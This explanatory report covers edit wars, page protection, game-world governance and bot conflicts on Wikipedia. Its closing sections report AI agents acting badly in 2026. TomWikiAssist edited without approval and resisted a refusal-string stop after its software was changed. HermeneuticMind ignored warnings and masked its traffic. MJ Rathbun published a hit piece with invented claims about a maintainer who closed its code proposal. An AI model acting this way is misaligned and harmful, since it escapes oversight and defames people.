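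The three-revert rule favours the larger side, since three editors who agree can make nine reverts in a day while a lone opponent can make three. The policy treats this partly as an advantage, because another editor independently making the same revert is some evidence of consensus. Reverts from several accounts run by one person provide no such evidence, so the limit applies per person, not per account. Administrators can only enforce this if they work out which accounts belong to the same person.

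No study seems to isolate the rule's effect. The low level of conflict in 2010 is weak evidence that it works, because the rule was already in force and there was no comparable Wikipedia without it. The rule probably slows edit wars, since it gives administrators a clear reason to act before anyone has decided who is right about the content.

### Talk, protection and arbitration

Every article can have a talk page, where editors discuss changes. In the English edition, articles with higher M scores tended to have longer talk pages (a correlation of 0.54). In the Hungarian edition, editors mostly fought in the articles themselves. Yasseri and colleagues conclude that talk pages reflect conflict but do not reduce it. In the discussions they read, people rarely changed their minds, and debates ended mostly because outsiders intervened, editors became exhausted, or one side outnumbered the other.

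The correlation alone doesn't show that discussion is useless, because people have more to discuss when they disagree. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) summarises more encouraging research on how articles approach a neutral point of view (NPOV). Articles become more moderate in tone as they receive more edits. Slanted articles attract opponents, the most biased contributors leave, and others restrain themselves. Groups with mixed political views also debate more constructively than uniform ones. Disagreement can therefore improve an article, although part of the improvement comes from contributors leaving.

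If a page attracts several troublemakers, an administrator can protect it. Semi-protection, the most common level, limits editing to accounts that are at least four days old and have made at least ten edits. A stricter level requires 30 days and 500 edits, and full protection allows only administrators to edit. Wikipedians often call this locking a page, but unlike a lock on a bank balance, semi-protection doesn't stop two established editors from making conflicting edits. Fewer than 1% of pages on the English edition are protected at any time, but they received 15% of views in 2022.

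Ruprechter and colleagues matched 24,154 articles that administrators had protected on request with 24,154 similar articles whose requests were refused, then compared their quality over the following 13 weeks. Protections of a week or more had a tiny average effect, with a brief dip in quality followed by a gain of about 2% of a standard deviation. Weak articles did slightly worse under protection, perhaps because it kept out people who would have improved them. Good articles appeared to hold their quality while similar unprotected ones declined, but some of the estimated gains were not statistically significant.

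The quality score depends on features such as length, sections and references, and does not assess accuracy. The study also did not measure how much vandalism or fighting protection prevented, which is its main purpose. Editing activity surged before a request for protection and fell immediately afterwards, whether or not the administrator granted it. An administrator who sees a page go quiet after protecting it may therefore credit the protection for a drop in activity that would have happened anyway.

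Protection can also change who takes part. *Peer-Produced Moderation* (Ajmani, Vincent and Chancellor, 2023) found that protected articles on internet culture lost many of their editors. The team later compared protected articles with similar unprotected ones, and Ajmani (2023) reported that some pages gained many editors while others lost many, with no way to predict which would happen to a given page.

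The hardest disputes on the English edition go to the Arbitration Committee, whose elected volunteers can impose penalties. *Conflict and Control* counts 1,483 proposed cases from 2004 to 2023, or about 74 a year. On the French edition, only about 100 of 31,000 users were involved in an arbitration over five years, according to *Managing conflicts between users in Wikipedia* (2008). Those who appeared most often were mainly heavy contributors, and many had brought the cases themselves. These numbers suggest that most disputes end earlier, but they don't measure whether the rulings last. The Spanish edition's editors closed their committee after two years.

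### What enforcement cost newcomers

The number of active editors on English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined. Halfaker and colleagues studied whether Wikipedia was attracting worse newcomers or driving away good ones. Volunteers examined the first edits of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, without seeing the dates, and judged whether each person was trying to help. The share judged to be well-meaning fell from 92% to 80% between early 2005 and early 2006, then held fairly steady.

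Outcomes for well-meaning newcomers changed much more. In early 2006, 6.1% of them had an edit reverted in their first session, and 25.6% were still editing at least two months later. In early 2007, the figures were 18.2% and 11.7%. Each percentage is based on only about 80 people, but the share who stayed did not recover in later years.

How editors rejected newcomers' work also seemed to matter. When a newcomer used the talk page to discuss a revert, editors who had reverted by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010. Twinkle users replied 53% of the time on average, and Huggle users only 7%. Over the years, 918 newcomers tried to start such a conversation after a revert by a bot or tool, but none of the major bots could reply.

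In a statistical model of 1,708 well-meaning newcomers, a revert in the first session was associated with 39% lower odds of staying. If the revert was made with a tool, the odds were a further 88% lower, with an uncertainty range of about 3% to 99%. In a larger sample of 100,000 newcomers, which included vandals, the additional reduction was estimated more precisely at 49%. Both results are correlations, and newcomers reverted with a tool may differ from the others in ways the models didn't capture.

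Reverts in the first session can directly explain at most about a quarter of the decline in newcomer retention. Suppose that every reverted newcomer left for good and that nothing else changed. When 6.1% were reverted, the 25.6% who stayed all came from the other 93.9%, so 27.3% of unreverted newcomers stayed. Raising the reverted share to 18.2% would then lower overall retention to 81.8% × 27.3%, or 22.3%, a drop of 3.3 percentage points. Retention actually fell by 13.9 points, to 11.7%.

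The timing also suggests that the tools didn't start the decline in retention, though they may have helped keep retention low. Their share of reverts against well-meaning newcomers was zero in 2006 and reached 40% only in 2010, after most of the decline.

Halfaker and colleagues point to other obstacles, including deleted articles and rules that became harder to change. Editors accepted 27 of 217 proposed policies in 2005 and 24 of 348 in 2006. By 2011 they proposed only 16 a year, and newer editors' changes to existing policies were more likely to be reverted. Researchers later repeated several of the tests on hundreds of wikis hosted by Wikia and reproduced the findings they could check, so the pattern is not unique to Wikipedia.

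Wikipedia has tried to be more welcoming to newcomers. Morgan, Bouterse and colleagues (2013) describe the Teahouse, a pilot project that gave them a friendly place to ask experienced editors for help. Filtering remains a problem for open sites in general. According to a University of Washington profile (2025), the researcher Benjamin Mako Hill is developing filters for his team's own site that block bad contributions while rejecting fewer good ones.

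## What happens in online worlds with few rules?

Wikipedia's editors can undo damage with a click, and its administrators can block the people who cause it. Some online worlds lack one or both of these protections. Most accounts of these worlds come from their makers, players and journalists. Minecraft is the exception, because researchers have been able to collect data from the game's thousands of independently run servers.

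### A million checkboxes

In June 2024, programmer Nolen Royalty put a million checkboxes on a web page. Any visitor could check or uncheck any box, and everyone saw the change immediately. *The Secret Inside One Million Checkboxes* (Royalty, 2024) reports that 500,000 players checked more than 650 million boxes in two weeks. That is about 1,300 per player, compared with 14 pixels per player on r/place in 2017, where a timer slowed everyone down. The number of players is a rough estimate because Royalty counted internet addresses, and people can share an address or use more than one.

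Royalty set no goal, but players soon split into those who wanted every box checked and those who wanted to stop them. In *One Million Checkboxes*, an interview on the podcast CoRecursive, he recalled people who followed a stranger around the page, unchecking boxes and imagining how angry the stranger must be, though they could not know whether the stranger had noticed.

Royalty expected obscene drawings and tried to prevent them by making the number of boxes in a row depend on the width of the browser window, so that a picture drawn in one window would look scrambled in a window of a different width. A group of mostly teenage programmers got around this by downloading the state of all the boxes and treating it as an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. They wrote bots that drew pictures and restored any box that someone else changed. To find recruits, they wrote a web address in binary, with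 eight boxes to a character, where only people inspecting the raw data would notice it. The group grew from under 20 members to more than 60.

Two bots drawing in the same place would have overwritten each other forever, so the members kept track of who was drawing where. They also left the top and bottom rows alone, because they thought most visitors played there. But one set of bot writers outside the group fought it for space to draw the logo of the video game Osu!, and others ran scripts that unchecked every box they could. Royalty received hundreds of messages about bots, many from people who said bots had ruined the site.

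The rate limits on One Million Checkboxes made large drawings harder but did not stop them. In *Scaling One Million Checkboxes to 650,000,000 checks*, Royalty (2024) explains that he first capped requests per visit and new visits per internet address, hoping to stop spam without shutting out students who shared a school's address. He soon removed the second cap because it strained his database. After he and a friend made the server much faster, bots flooded it with traffic, and the two had to add stricter limits. The bot writers responded by collecting more internet addresses, including some from home connections. Those with the most addresses could make the biggest drawings, so the limits rewarded people for appearing to be many people, as in a Sybil attack.

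On 11 July Royalty ended the contest by making checked boxes freeze unless someone unchecked them quickly. The uncheckers could no longer win back boxes they had lost, and the page filled up that day. All of this comes from a memoir by someone who admired the bot writers, and it does not measure how much of the activity came from their bots.

### Hiding on 2b2t

In Minecraft, players gather materials and build with blocks in a world that the software generates as they explore. Each server has its own world, and most have an administrator who can ban people. The operators of 2b2t, a server that opened in December 2010, have never reset its map, and they let players kill each other, cheat with modified software and destroy anything they find. In 2025 the operators banned hateful content, but not destruction. Journalists and players have written the history of 2b2t, sometimes about events they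 took part in, and nobody has measured how typical those events are.

New players arrive near the centre of the map, where earlier players have used up or destroyed the resources for thousands of blocks in every direction. Some players also set traps there. Starvation is the most common cause of death, because a player without food or cheats can travel only about 1,500 blocks.

Experienced players live far from the centre and hide their supplies. Distance protects them because the area an enemy must search grows with the square of the distance. Suppose a searcher travels ten blocks a second and sees everything within 100 blocks on either side. Searching a square that extends 10,000 blocks from the centre in each direction would take about 56 hours, and searching one that extends 100,000 blocks would take about 230 days.

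Hiding a base works only while its location stays secret. In 2018 a group of players found a way to crash the 2b2t server by requesting distant terrain. The software's developers fixed this by making the server answer such requests only for places near a player, which let anyone who knew about the flaw find out where people were. When the server limited the number of requests, the group wrote a program that tracked players with fewer requests by predicting their movements. Over three years the group located about 15,000 bases. An allied group raided many of them and invented stories to explain how it had found them. The raids became much harder only in July 2021, when the server's operator removed the flaw.

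Players have also built long roads that others use, and they sometimes band together. In 2016 a popular YouTuber's video brought in thousands of newcomers, some of whom destroyed old monuments. A loose group of veterans formed to kill the newcomers and make the arrival area even harder to leave. As with the streamers on r/place, an outside audience disrupted arrangements that had depended on few people being present.

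### Alliances in EVE Online

Players form large organisations in EVE Online, a space game set in a single universe of more than 7,500 star systems. Players form corporations, corporations form alliances, and alliances join coalitions. The software has no formal way to create a coalition, so coalitions rest entirely on agreements between players.

In 2014, alliances in EVE Online claimed star systems by placing a device in each one and paying a regular bill to the game's police force. Attackers then had to wait several days to finish capturing a system, which gave the defenders time to gather. On r/place, by contrast, a group could lose its picture overnight. EVE's software gives property some protection, but it lets players spy on each other and break treaties.

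Alliances need hierarchy because war takes a lot of coordinated work. Titans, the largest ships, take weeks to build, and a fleet needs scouts, supplies, pilots in several time zones and someone who can choose targets quickly. Alliances also need diplomacy because few can win a large war alone, and allies can leave whenever they like.

In the Halloween War, which began in late October 2013, the CFC coalition and its Russian allies fought the N3 coalition and Pandemic Legion. The largest battle began on 27 January 2014, when the N3 side lost its claim to a system called B-R5RB over an unpaid bill. Engadget's *EVE Evolved* (2014) reports that someone had forgotten to turn on automatic payment. A commander on the losing side insisted that it was on and that the account had enough money, so a software fault or sabotage is also possible. PC Gamer's *EVE Online's biggest ever battle* points out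 that the bill only triggered the battle, since the war had been going on for months. Pandemic Legion based its fleets in B-R5RB, so capturing the system would trap hundreds of its ships.

The fighting at B-R5RB in EVE Online lasted 21 hours and involved 7,548 characters from 717 corporations and 55 alliances. The software slowed the game to a tenth of its normal speed to keep up with the load. The N3 side lost 59 titans and the CFC side lost 16. No earlier battle had destroyed more than 12 titans, according to the developer's report, *The Bloodbath of B-R5RB, Gaming’s Most Destructive Battle Ever*.

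The counts of ships and characters come from the developer's records and are more reliable than early news reports. PC Gamer, for instance, reported losses of 40 to 50 titans on one side and 20 to 25 on the other. The widely repeated cost of $300,000 or more was converted from game currency, and players did not spend that much real money on the lost ships.

The winners of the battle soon lost the territory they had gained. The CFC and its Russian allies captured 23 systems within days, but the CFC then withdrew from the region and the Russian alliances began to quarrel among themselves. Within weeks N3 had retaken everything it had lost and conquered most of the Russian alliances' territory.

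### What 5,216 Minecraft servers had in common

*Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities* (Frey and Sumner, 2019) compares thousands of amateur-run Minecraft servers to study which rules usually help a community last, a question that can't be answered from a few famous worlds. A server usually starts with almost no rules and one administrator who makes all the decisions. The administrator has to deal with vandalism, limited in-game resources and limited computing power, since each additional player needs about a gigabyte of memory. Players who dislike a server can easily move to another.

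Frey and Sumner's software contacted about 370,000 servers several times a day between November 2014 and November 2016. They kept 5,216 that had survived at least a month, stayed close to the standard game and reported which plugins they used. Plugins are programs that add features to a server, and many enforce rules. Developers label their plugins by purpose, so Frey and Sumner could count each server's governance plugins and sort them into types.

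Counting plugins misses rules that people enforce themselves. *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions* (Krafft, Keegan and Frey, 2019) describes a group of friends who installed no rules and told each other off in person. A single plugin can also contain several rules, as *Governing online goods* (2022) notes, so the number of plugins is only a rough guide to how much governance a server has.

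Frey and Sumner measured a server's success by the size of its core group, the players who returned at least once a week for a month. The median core group was one person, and fewer than 5% of administrators built a group of more than four. For population, the researchers used the maximum number of players that the administrator allowed online at once, which had a median of six. This limit reflects how many players the administrator hoped to attract more than how many played.

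Among the 1,837 servers with a core group of at least two, those with higher player limits had more governance plugins. Frey and Sumner's estimates, which adjust for the server's age, its total number of plugins and other factors, imply that each extra governance plugin was associated with a limit about 6% higher, and ten extra with a limit nearly twice as high.

The table shows how different kinds of plugin were related to the player limit and, across all 5,216 servers, to the core group. Frey and Sumner classified plugins by how they work and by the problem they address, so one plugin can fall under two rows.

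| Kind of plugin | Example of what it does | More common with higher player limits? | Linked to a larger core group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator powers | Lets the administrator search players' belongings | Yes | No clear link |
| Bad behaviour | Bans vandals or restores damaged buildings | Yes | No clear link |
| Computing resources | Limits the size of the map to save disk space | Yes | Yes, increasingly so at higher limits |
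| In-game resources | Gives players private storage | No clear link | No clear link |
| Communication, information or trade | Adds voice chat or a market | No clear link | No clear link |

Servers with more governance plugins also tended to have larger core groups, but mainly when their limits were higher. With each doubling of the limit, the increase in core group size associated with one more governance plugin rose by about two percentage points. For plugins that managed computing resources, it rose by about eight points.

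Frey and Sumner conclude that communities benefit from a strong administrator, reasoning that players could leave if they disliked one. Their results support this only weakly. Administrators who planned for more players gave themselves more powers, but having more powers was not significantly linked to how many players kept coming back.

### Why the plugins may not be the cause

Frey and Sumner argue that a server cannot keep a large core group without first solving its resource problems. They acknowledge that they cannot prove this causal claim with their data, because nobody assigned plugins to servers at random. A growing group of regulars may prompt an administrator to install more plugins. A dedicated or charismatic administrator may attract players and also take more care with the software. The link with computing resources has a similar weakness, since someone who installs plugins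 to make a server run smoothly may also pay for a faster machine.

The way Frey and Sumner selected servers adds another problem. The supplement to their preprint (2018) gives how many servers remained at each stage of selection.

| Stage | Servers |
|---|---|
| Addresses collected | 376,576 |
| Ever responded | 157,747 |
| Stayed live for at least a month | 91,271 |
| Met the remaining conditions | 5,216 |

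The study excluded more than 66,000 servers that responded but did not last a month, which could make rules look more useful than they are. Suppose 100 servers start with many rules and 100 with few. Of those with many rules, 90 collapse within a month and ten build core groups of ten people. Of those with few rules, 20 collapse and 80 build core groups of two. Among the survivors, core groups are five times as large on servers with many rules. But across all the servers, counting collapsed ones as zero, the average core group is 1.0 person with many rules and 1.6 with few. The real bias could be smaller, or could make rules look less useful than they are, because the study has no data on the rules of the servers it excluded.

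Only about 10% of servers reported their plugins, and Frey and Sumner suspect that the administrators of those servers were unusually keen to recruit. The researchers also used only data from the month when each server's core group was largest. This made servers with different lifespans easier to compare but removed most of the information about whether rules came before or after growth.

A similar bias favours 2b2t because it is famous. It has lasted about 16 years with almost no rules, which shows that a server can survive that way, but most lawless servers that emptied within weeks left no history for journalists to cover.

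Zhong, Frey and Hilbert (2022), in *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution*, went back to the same two years of data and followed 14,859 servers over time. They used the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that divides the change in a trait's average into two parts:

Δz = Cov(w/w̄, z) + E(δ)

Here z is how much a server uses one type of rule, w is the server's success and w̄ is the average success. The first part, selection, is positive when servers that use that type of rule more do better. The second part is the average change within servers for all other reasons, such as imitation or chance.

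Suppose one server has six administrative plugins and 1.5 times the average success, while another has two plugins and half the average success. Selection raises the average number of plugins, weighted by success, from four to five. If servers also remove half a plugin each on average, the net increase is half a plugin.

Zhong and colleagues found strong selection for administrative rules and for rules that help administrators share information with players. Other forces made administrative rules less common. Their study is better evidence for strong administrators than the 2019 comparison because it tracks changes over time. But the selection result is still a correlation, which would also be positive if successful servers attracted administrators who liked having more control.

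## What happened when bots and AI agents joined communities run by people?

Bots made about 15% of all edits to Wikipedia in 2014. Some remove vandalism, which took longer when one of them, ClueBot NG, was down. Most do routine jobs, such as correcting spelling, repairing links and importing data. Each bot follows the rules its author wrote, so two bots with incompatible rules can keep undoing each other's edits until a person steps in.

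### 105 reverts per bot

Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017), in *Even good bots fight*, measured how often bots reverted each other. They collected the edits to 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to about 2010 and identified 1,549 bots. Like Yasseri and colleagues, they detected a revert when an article's text exactly matched an earlier version. They counted whoever had made the first edit after that earlier version as the one reverted. Suppose bot A saves an article, bot B changes a link in it, and A changes the link back. The text now matches A's earlier version, so A has reverted B.

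Over the ten years, the average bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times, while the average person reverted other people three times. Bots averaged 24 such reverts on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese. These figures mostly reflect how much bots edit. The gap between the German and Portuguese editions disappeared once Tsvetkova and colleagues adjusted for the number of edits, and reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's.

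Bots also reverted each other slowly. Reverts between the same two bots were typically about a month apart, while the gaps between two people's reverts clustered around two minutes, a day and a year. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggest that bots take longer because they work through articles systematically, whereas people get alerts about a few articles they care about. They also note that Wikipedia usually requires bots to wait ten seconds between edits, or five if they fight vandalism. This limit probably matters less, since a bot that edits every ten seconds can still make 8,640 edits a day.

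The most striking result was how evenly the reverts went back and forth. If A reverts B r₁ times and B reverts A r₂ times, the imbalance between them is

|r₁ − r₂| / (r₁ + r₂)

If one editor reverts another six times and is reverted four times in return, the imbalance is 0.2. If one editor makes all ten reverts, it is 1. Most pairs of people scored 1 because one person did all the reverting, while many pairs of bots scored close to 0. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots designed to help could end up in continuous disagreement, probably because their owners had no formal way to coordinate.

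However, the imbalance score combines all the articles on which two bots met. If bot A reverts bot B on the article about Estonia and B reverts A on the article about Niels Bohr, the pair scores as perfectly balanced, although the bots did not revert each other on the same article.

### What the bots were doing

Tsvetkova and colleagues noticed that most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions, such as the link from the English article on Japan to the French one. Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, investigated the purpose of those bots' edits. Both had contributed to Wikipedia for over a decade, and Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs it, so they knew the site well but were not neutral about its reputation. They published their data and code so others could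 check the results.

One of their examples concerns the Wikipedia article on relations between Japan and the United States. Wikipedia keeps an article's old titles as redirects, pages that send readers to the current title. In 2008 an editor replaced the hyphen in the title with a dash, which turned the hyphenated title into a redirect. In February 2009 another editor put spaces around the dash. The hyphenated title now led to a second redirect, so a bot called Xqbot pointed it straight at the new title. Seven months later, a third editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot pointed the hyphenated title back to the unspaced one. This restored the exact earlier text of the redirect, so it counts as one bot reverting another. But both bots were running the same code for the same purpose, and any disagreement was between the people choosing the title.

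The largest apparent bot fight was a planned clean-up. In March 2013, Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots on English Wikipedia in 20 days. Until then, every article had stored its own links to versions in other languages, which bots kept up to date. Wikipedia had just moved these links to a central database called Wikidata, and Addbot removed the copies that were no longer needed. Its operator had asked for permission and announced the work in advance.

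Geiger and Halfaker collected all 924,945 reverts between bots in seven language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2016, of which 561,936 were in articles. They sorted these using edit summaries, the short notes bots leave to explain each edit. They wrote more than 60 search patterns for different kinds of work and checked random samples to make sure each pattern caught the right edits. Redirects and links between languages accounted for about 96% of the reverts in articles. Only 3.5% were known fights, had the word "revert" in the summary or fitted no category, so they put genuine conflict at no more than 4%.

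They also made a narrower estimate by counting only cases where two bots reverted each other more than once on the same page, each time within 180 days of the edit being undone.

| Reverts between bots in articles | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 561,936 | 100% |
| Repeated on the same page, within 180 days | 30,642 | 5.5% |
| The same, without routine maintenance | 3,007 | 0.5% |

The last step removes about nine-tenths of the repeated reverts, so the 0.5% estimate depends heavily on Geiger and Halfaker's judgment that maintenance is not conflict. Their examples make this convincing for redirects and language links. The edit summaries are weaker evidence, because they describe what a bot's developer meant it to do, and a faulty bot may do something else. The estimate also leaves out one-sided damage, where one bot ruins a page once and another repairs it.

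Tsvetkova and colleagues established that bots often reverted each other's edits, and that these reverts were slow and went in both directions. Geiger and Halfaker showed that the reverts were seldom fights. In 94% of cases the reverted bot did not respond on the same article, and the median revert undid an edit that was 62 days old. A count of overwritten work is therefore a poor measure of conflict. The same was true on r/place, where most pixels would have been overwritten even if everyone had cooperated. Repeated, rapid reverts on the same item are better evidence of conflict, but someone still has to check whether the two sides had different goals.

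### The fights that remained

In July 2016, AnomieBOT and CyberBot II reverted each other 41 times in four days on an article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic. CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies of dead web links, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT repaired the reference, and CyberBot II deleted it again. The two bots made 396 such reverts across 15 pages, while CyberBot II's edit summaries still described its edits as rescuing sources. After editors complained, CyberBot II's developer quickly switched it off and fixed the bug.

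A slower fight lasted from April 2010 to October 2012. Mathbot, which maintained lists of mathematical topics, wrote links in a long form that repeated the article's name. FrescoBot shortened them every month or two, and Mathbot's next daily update restored the long form. Nobody noticed for more than two years. Once somebody raised it, the fix was easy because neither owner cared about the long form.

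Mathbot also caused a disagreement among people. Its lists linked to redirects and to pages that give several meanings of a term, and Wikipedia's guidelines discourage such links in articles. Other bots corrected the links, and Mathbot restored the originals. Its developer argued that mathematicians used the lists to organise their work, while the other bots' owners wanted such lists kept out of the encyclopedia proper. After two months and 17,500 words of discussion, they agreed that Mathbot would follow the guidelines in its public lists and keep separate ones for the mathematicians.

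The logs looked much the same in both cases, although CyberBot II needed repair and Mathbot's links to redirects required negotiation. Wikipedia's editors had already noticed and settled every bot fight that Geiger and Halfaker found. The two may have missed some, particularly outside English Wikipedia, the edition they knew best.

### How Wikipedia approves bots

English Wikipedia has had a Bot Approvals Group in some form since 2004, so Tsvetkova and colleagues were wrong to suggest that bot owners lacked any formal way to coordinate. Anyone who wants to run a bot on articles must describe a specific task to the group, and any editor can object. Approval covers only that task, and Addbot's removal of language links was the 32nd task its operator had applied for.

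Every bot also needs an operator who answers for it. The bot has its own account, usually with "bot" in the name, and its user page links to the operator's account. Operators may use pseudonyms, since editors only need to know where to reach them. An operator who ignores complaints can lose approval for the bot. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, approval also lapses if both the bot and its operator are inactive for two years.

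New bots usually run a short trial. *Bot policy/Archive 23* (2008), from Wikipedia's bot policy talk page, includes an editor's complaint about a faulty bot that made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours before anyone noticed. The editor proposed limiting new bots to five edits a minute for their first 1,000 edits. Another replied that trials were typically set at 50 or 100 edits, so speed didn't matter. A 50-edit trial limits the damage even when nobody is watching, while a bot that only has to wait ten seconds between edits can still make 720 in two hours.

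If an approved bot goes wrong, any administrator can block its account immediately, without waiting for the operator. English Wikipedia had about 1,250 administrators in 2017, so one was probably available at any hour. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and approval can make this harder because most approved bots carry a flag that hides their edits from the default list of recent changes, to stop them from swamping it. The approvals group sometimes withholds the flag so that people can keep watching a bot's edits.

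It is hard to say how much these rules reduced fighting. Reverts between bots in English articles fell from 99,694 in 2013 to 13,245 in 2016, but the 2013 figure included Addbot's clean-up, and Wikidata then ended much of the work that had led to reverts. The rules' clearest benefit was that editors could stop a faulty bot and knew whom to ask to fix it.

### AI agents on Wikipedia

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing English Wikipedia. It created articles on subjects such as Long Bets, a site for long-term predictions, and scalable oversight, a topic in AI safety. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* (2026) is the fullest report of what followed. On 6 March, volunteers who check new articles flagged the writing as machine-made. The account then disclosed that it was an AI agent built on Anthropic's model Claude. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that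 lets people run an agent on their own computer with little supervision.

An editor posted a string of characters that makes Claude models refuse to continue, and the agent fell silent. According to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026), another editor blocked the account for running unapproved bot scripts, and the agent later acknowledged on its blog that it had not applied for approval.

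Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own talk page. Less than a week later, the editor who had imposed the block asked the agent there what it was for. It answered at length and named its operator. Someone posted the refusal string again, but this time it had no effect. An editor later found signs in public code records that the operator had changed the software between the two attempts. The agent then posted a complaint that cited Wikipedia's rules on civility and harassment. It objected to the refusal string and to an editor's use of "clanker", an insult for robots. Because the block prevented it from filing a formal complaint, it asked any uninvolved editor to file one for it. In response, editors removed its access to the talk page.

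The agent then wrote about the dispute on its own blog and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* (2026) describes the posts as complaints about how editors had questioned the agent. Its operator, a technology executive, said he might have suggested that it write about the episode, according to Particle.news' *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text* (2026).

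The refusal string worked as an emergency stop only until the operator changed the agent's software, and it would never have worked on another company's model. Wikipedia's own servers enforced the block, so it didn't depend on the agent's software. But a block applies only to an account, and an operator can open another. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It had ignored warnings and connected through home internet addresses, which helps disguise where traffic comes from. It stopped when editors confronted it, and an administrator blocked it.

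Editors had been debating such agents since mid-February. Some argued that the rule against bot-like editing already covered them. Others replied that the rule was meant for programs that edit quickly and in bulk, while an AI agent can work at a person's pace and write a different summary each time. One editor pointed out that people would have to respond the same way to an agent and to a person pretending to be one.

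On 20 March, English Wikipedia banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content. Its previous rule had covered only new articles written from scratch. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that the ban had overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. The ban has an exception for translation, and editors may still use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. The proposer, Ilyas Lebleu, cited problems with both people and AI agents. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* (2026), administrators had been receiving more and more reports about machine-written text, and editors were struggling to keep up.

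The rule can be hard to enforce. Editors should not rely on writing style alone to decide that a model wrote something, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). They should consider whether the text meets Wikipedia's standards and what else the contributor has done. Repeated misuse can lead to a block, which the contributor can appeal. These provisions protect people who write like a chatbot, but they may also let an agent with a clean record and plausible sources escape notice.

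Wikipedia relies on bot operators to apply for approval. Most have good reason to, since an unapproved bot that makes thousands of edits is easy to spot and block. The operator of an agent that makes ten edits a day has much less to gain from applying, and under the new rule could not get permission for it to write articles anyway. TomWikiAssist disclosed what it was when editors questioned it, and HermeneuticMind attracted attention by ignoring warnings. Editors can catch careless agents like these, but it is unclear from these two cases how many careful ones they have missed.

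### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, a month before TomWikiAssist appeared, another OpenClaw agent proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. The agent called itself MJ Rathbun. Matplotlib gets about 130 million downloads a month. Anyone may propose a change to its code, but only its volunteer maintainers can accept one. One of them, Scott Shambaugh, closed the agent's proposal because matplotlib requires a person who understands the change to take part in each contribution.

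The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words that attacked Shambaugh by name, and linked to it from the discussion of its code. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) describes how the agent had searched his past contributions and personal information for material. The agent accused him of prejudice, hypocrisy and fear of competition, and presented invented details as facts. It later posted an apology but continued to propose changes to other projects.

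In its post, the agent argued that the maintainers should judge code on its merits. But they had reserved this task for newcomers by labelling it a good first issue. In a follow-up, Shambaugh explains that he spent longer describing the problem and measuring the possible gain than he would have needed to make the change himself. He did this to give a new programmer some practice and perhaps gain a long-term contributor, and accepting an agent's finished code would have defeated that purpose. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone.

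Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where people had linked to the agent's post without the rest of the discussion. The news site Ars Technica then ran a story containing quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. It withdrew the story and apologised.

### Who directed the agent?

Shambaugh found from activity records on GitHub, which hosts matplotlib's code, that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. It had published the attack eight hours into that period. This pattern is good evidence that software was running the account, but it does not rule out a short instruction from a person at the right moment.

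The operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. According to the operator's statement, which Shambaugh published, the agent was instructed to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied having ordered the attack or read it before publication, and claimed that after people objected, they told the agent only that it "should act more professional".

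The operator also released the file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to hold strong opinions, not back down and support free speech. It also included an instruction not to be an asshole, and nothing in it called for attacks on anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared, so it is unclear whether a person or the agent wrote them.

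Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without its operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. As evidence that the agent acted alone, he notes that it researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could, that its style differed from the operator's, and that it apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for someone trying to cause trouble. However, the operator could have messaged the agent at any time, and no outsider has seen the operator's messages.

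These odds are one person's judgment. The speed and style of the posts show that a model wrote them, but not who wanted them written. The best evidence that nobody ordered the attack is a statement from the agent's anonymous operator, who had an obvious reason to deny ordering it. Even by that account, the operator had given the agent a public blog and told it to answer critics without asking first.

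Matplotlib's maintainers kept control of their code throughout because the agent could propose changes but not make them. However, they had no one to contact about the agent. CyberBot II's developer switched the bot off soon after editors complained, because Wikipedia's rules had made sure that they could find the developer. Shambaugh had to appeal publicly for the agent's operator to come forward, and the operator left the agent running for six days after the attack.

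## What happened when trading programs competed over one market or ledger?

Wikipedia's bots rarely fought because their owners mostly had compatible goals, but trading bots often pursue the same profit, which only one of them can take. Some of the best evidence of how they compete comes from blockchains, where every completed trade is public.

A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers. A write to it is called a transaction, such as a payment or a trade. The computers group transactions into batches called blocks and apply the transactions one at a time, so each acts on the ledger as the previous one left it. Ethereum, a large blockchain, also runs smart contracts, which are small programs that can hold money and trade it by fixed rules.

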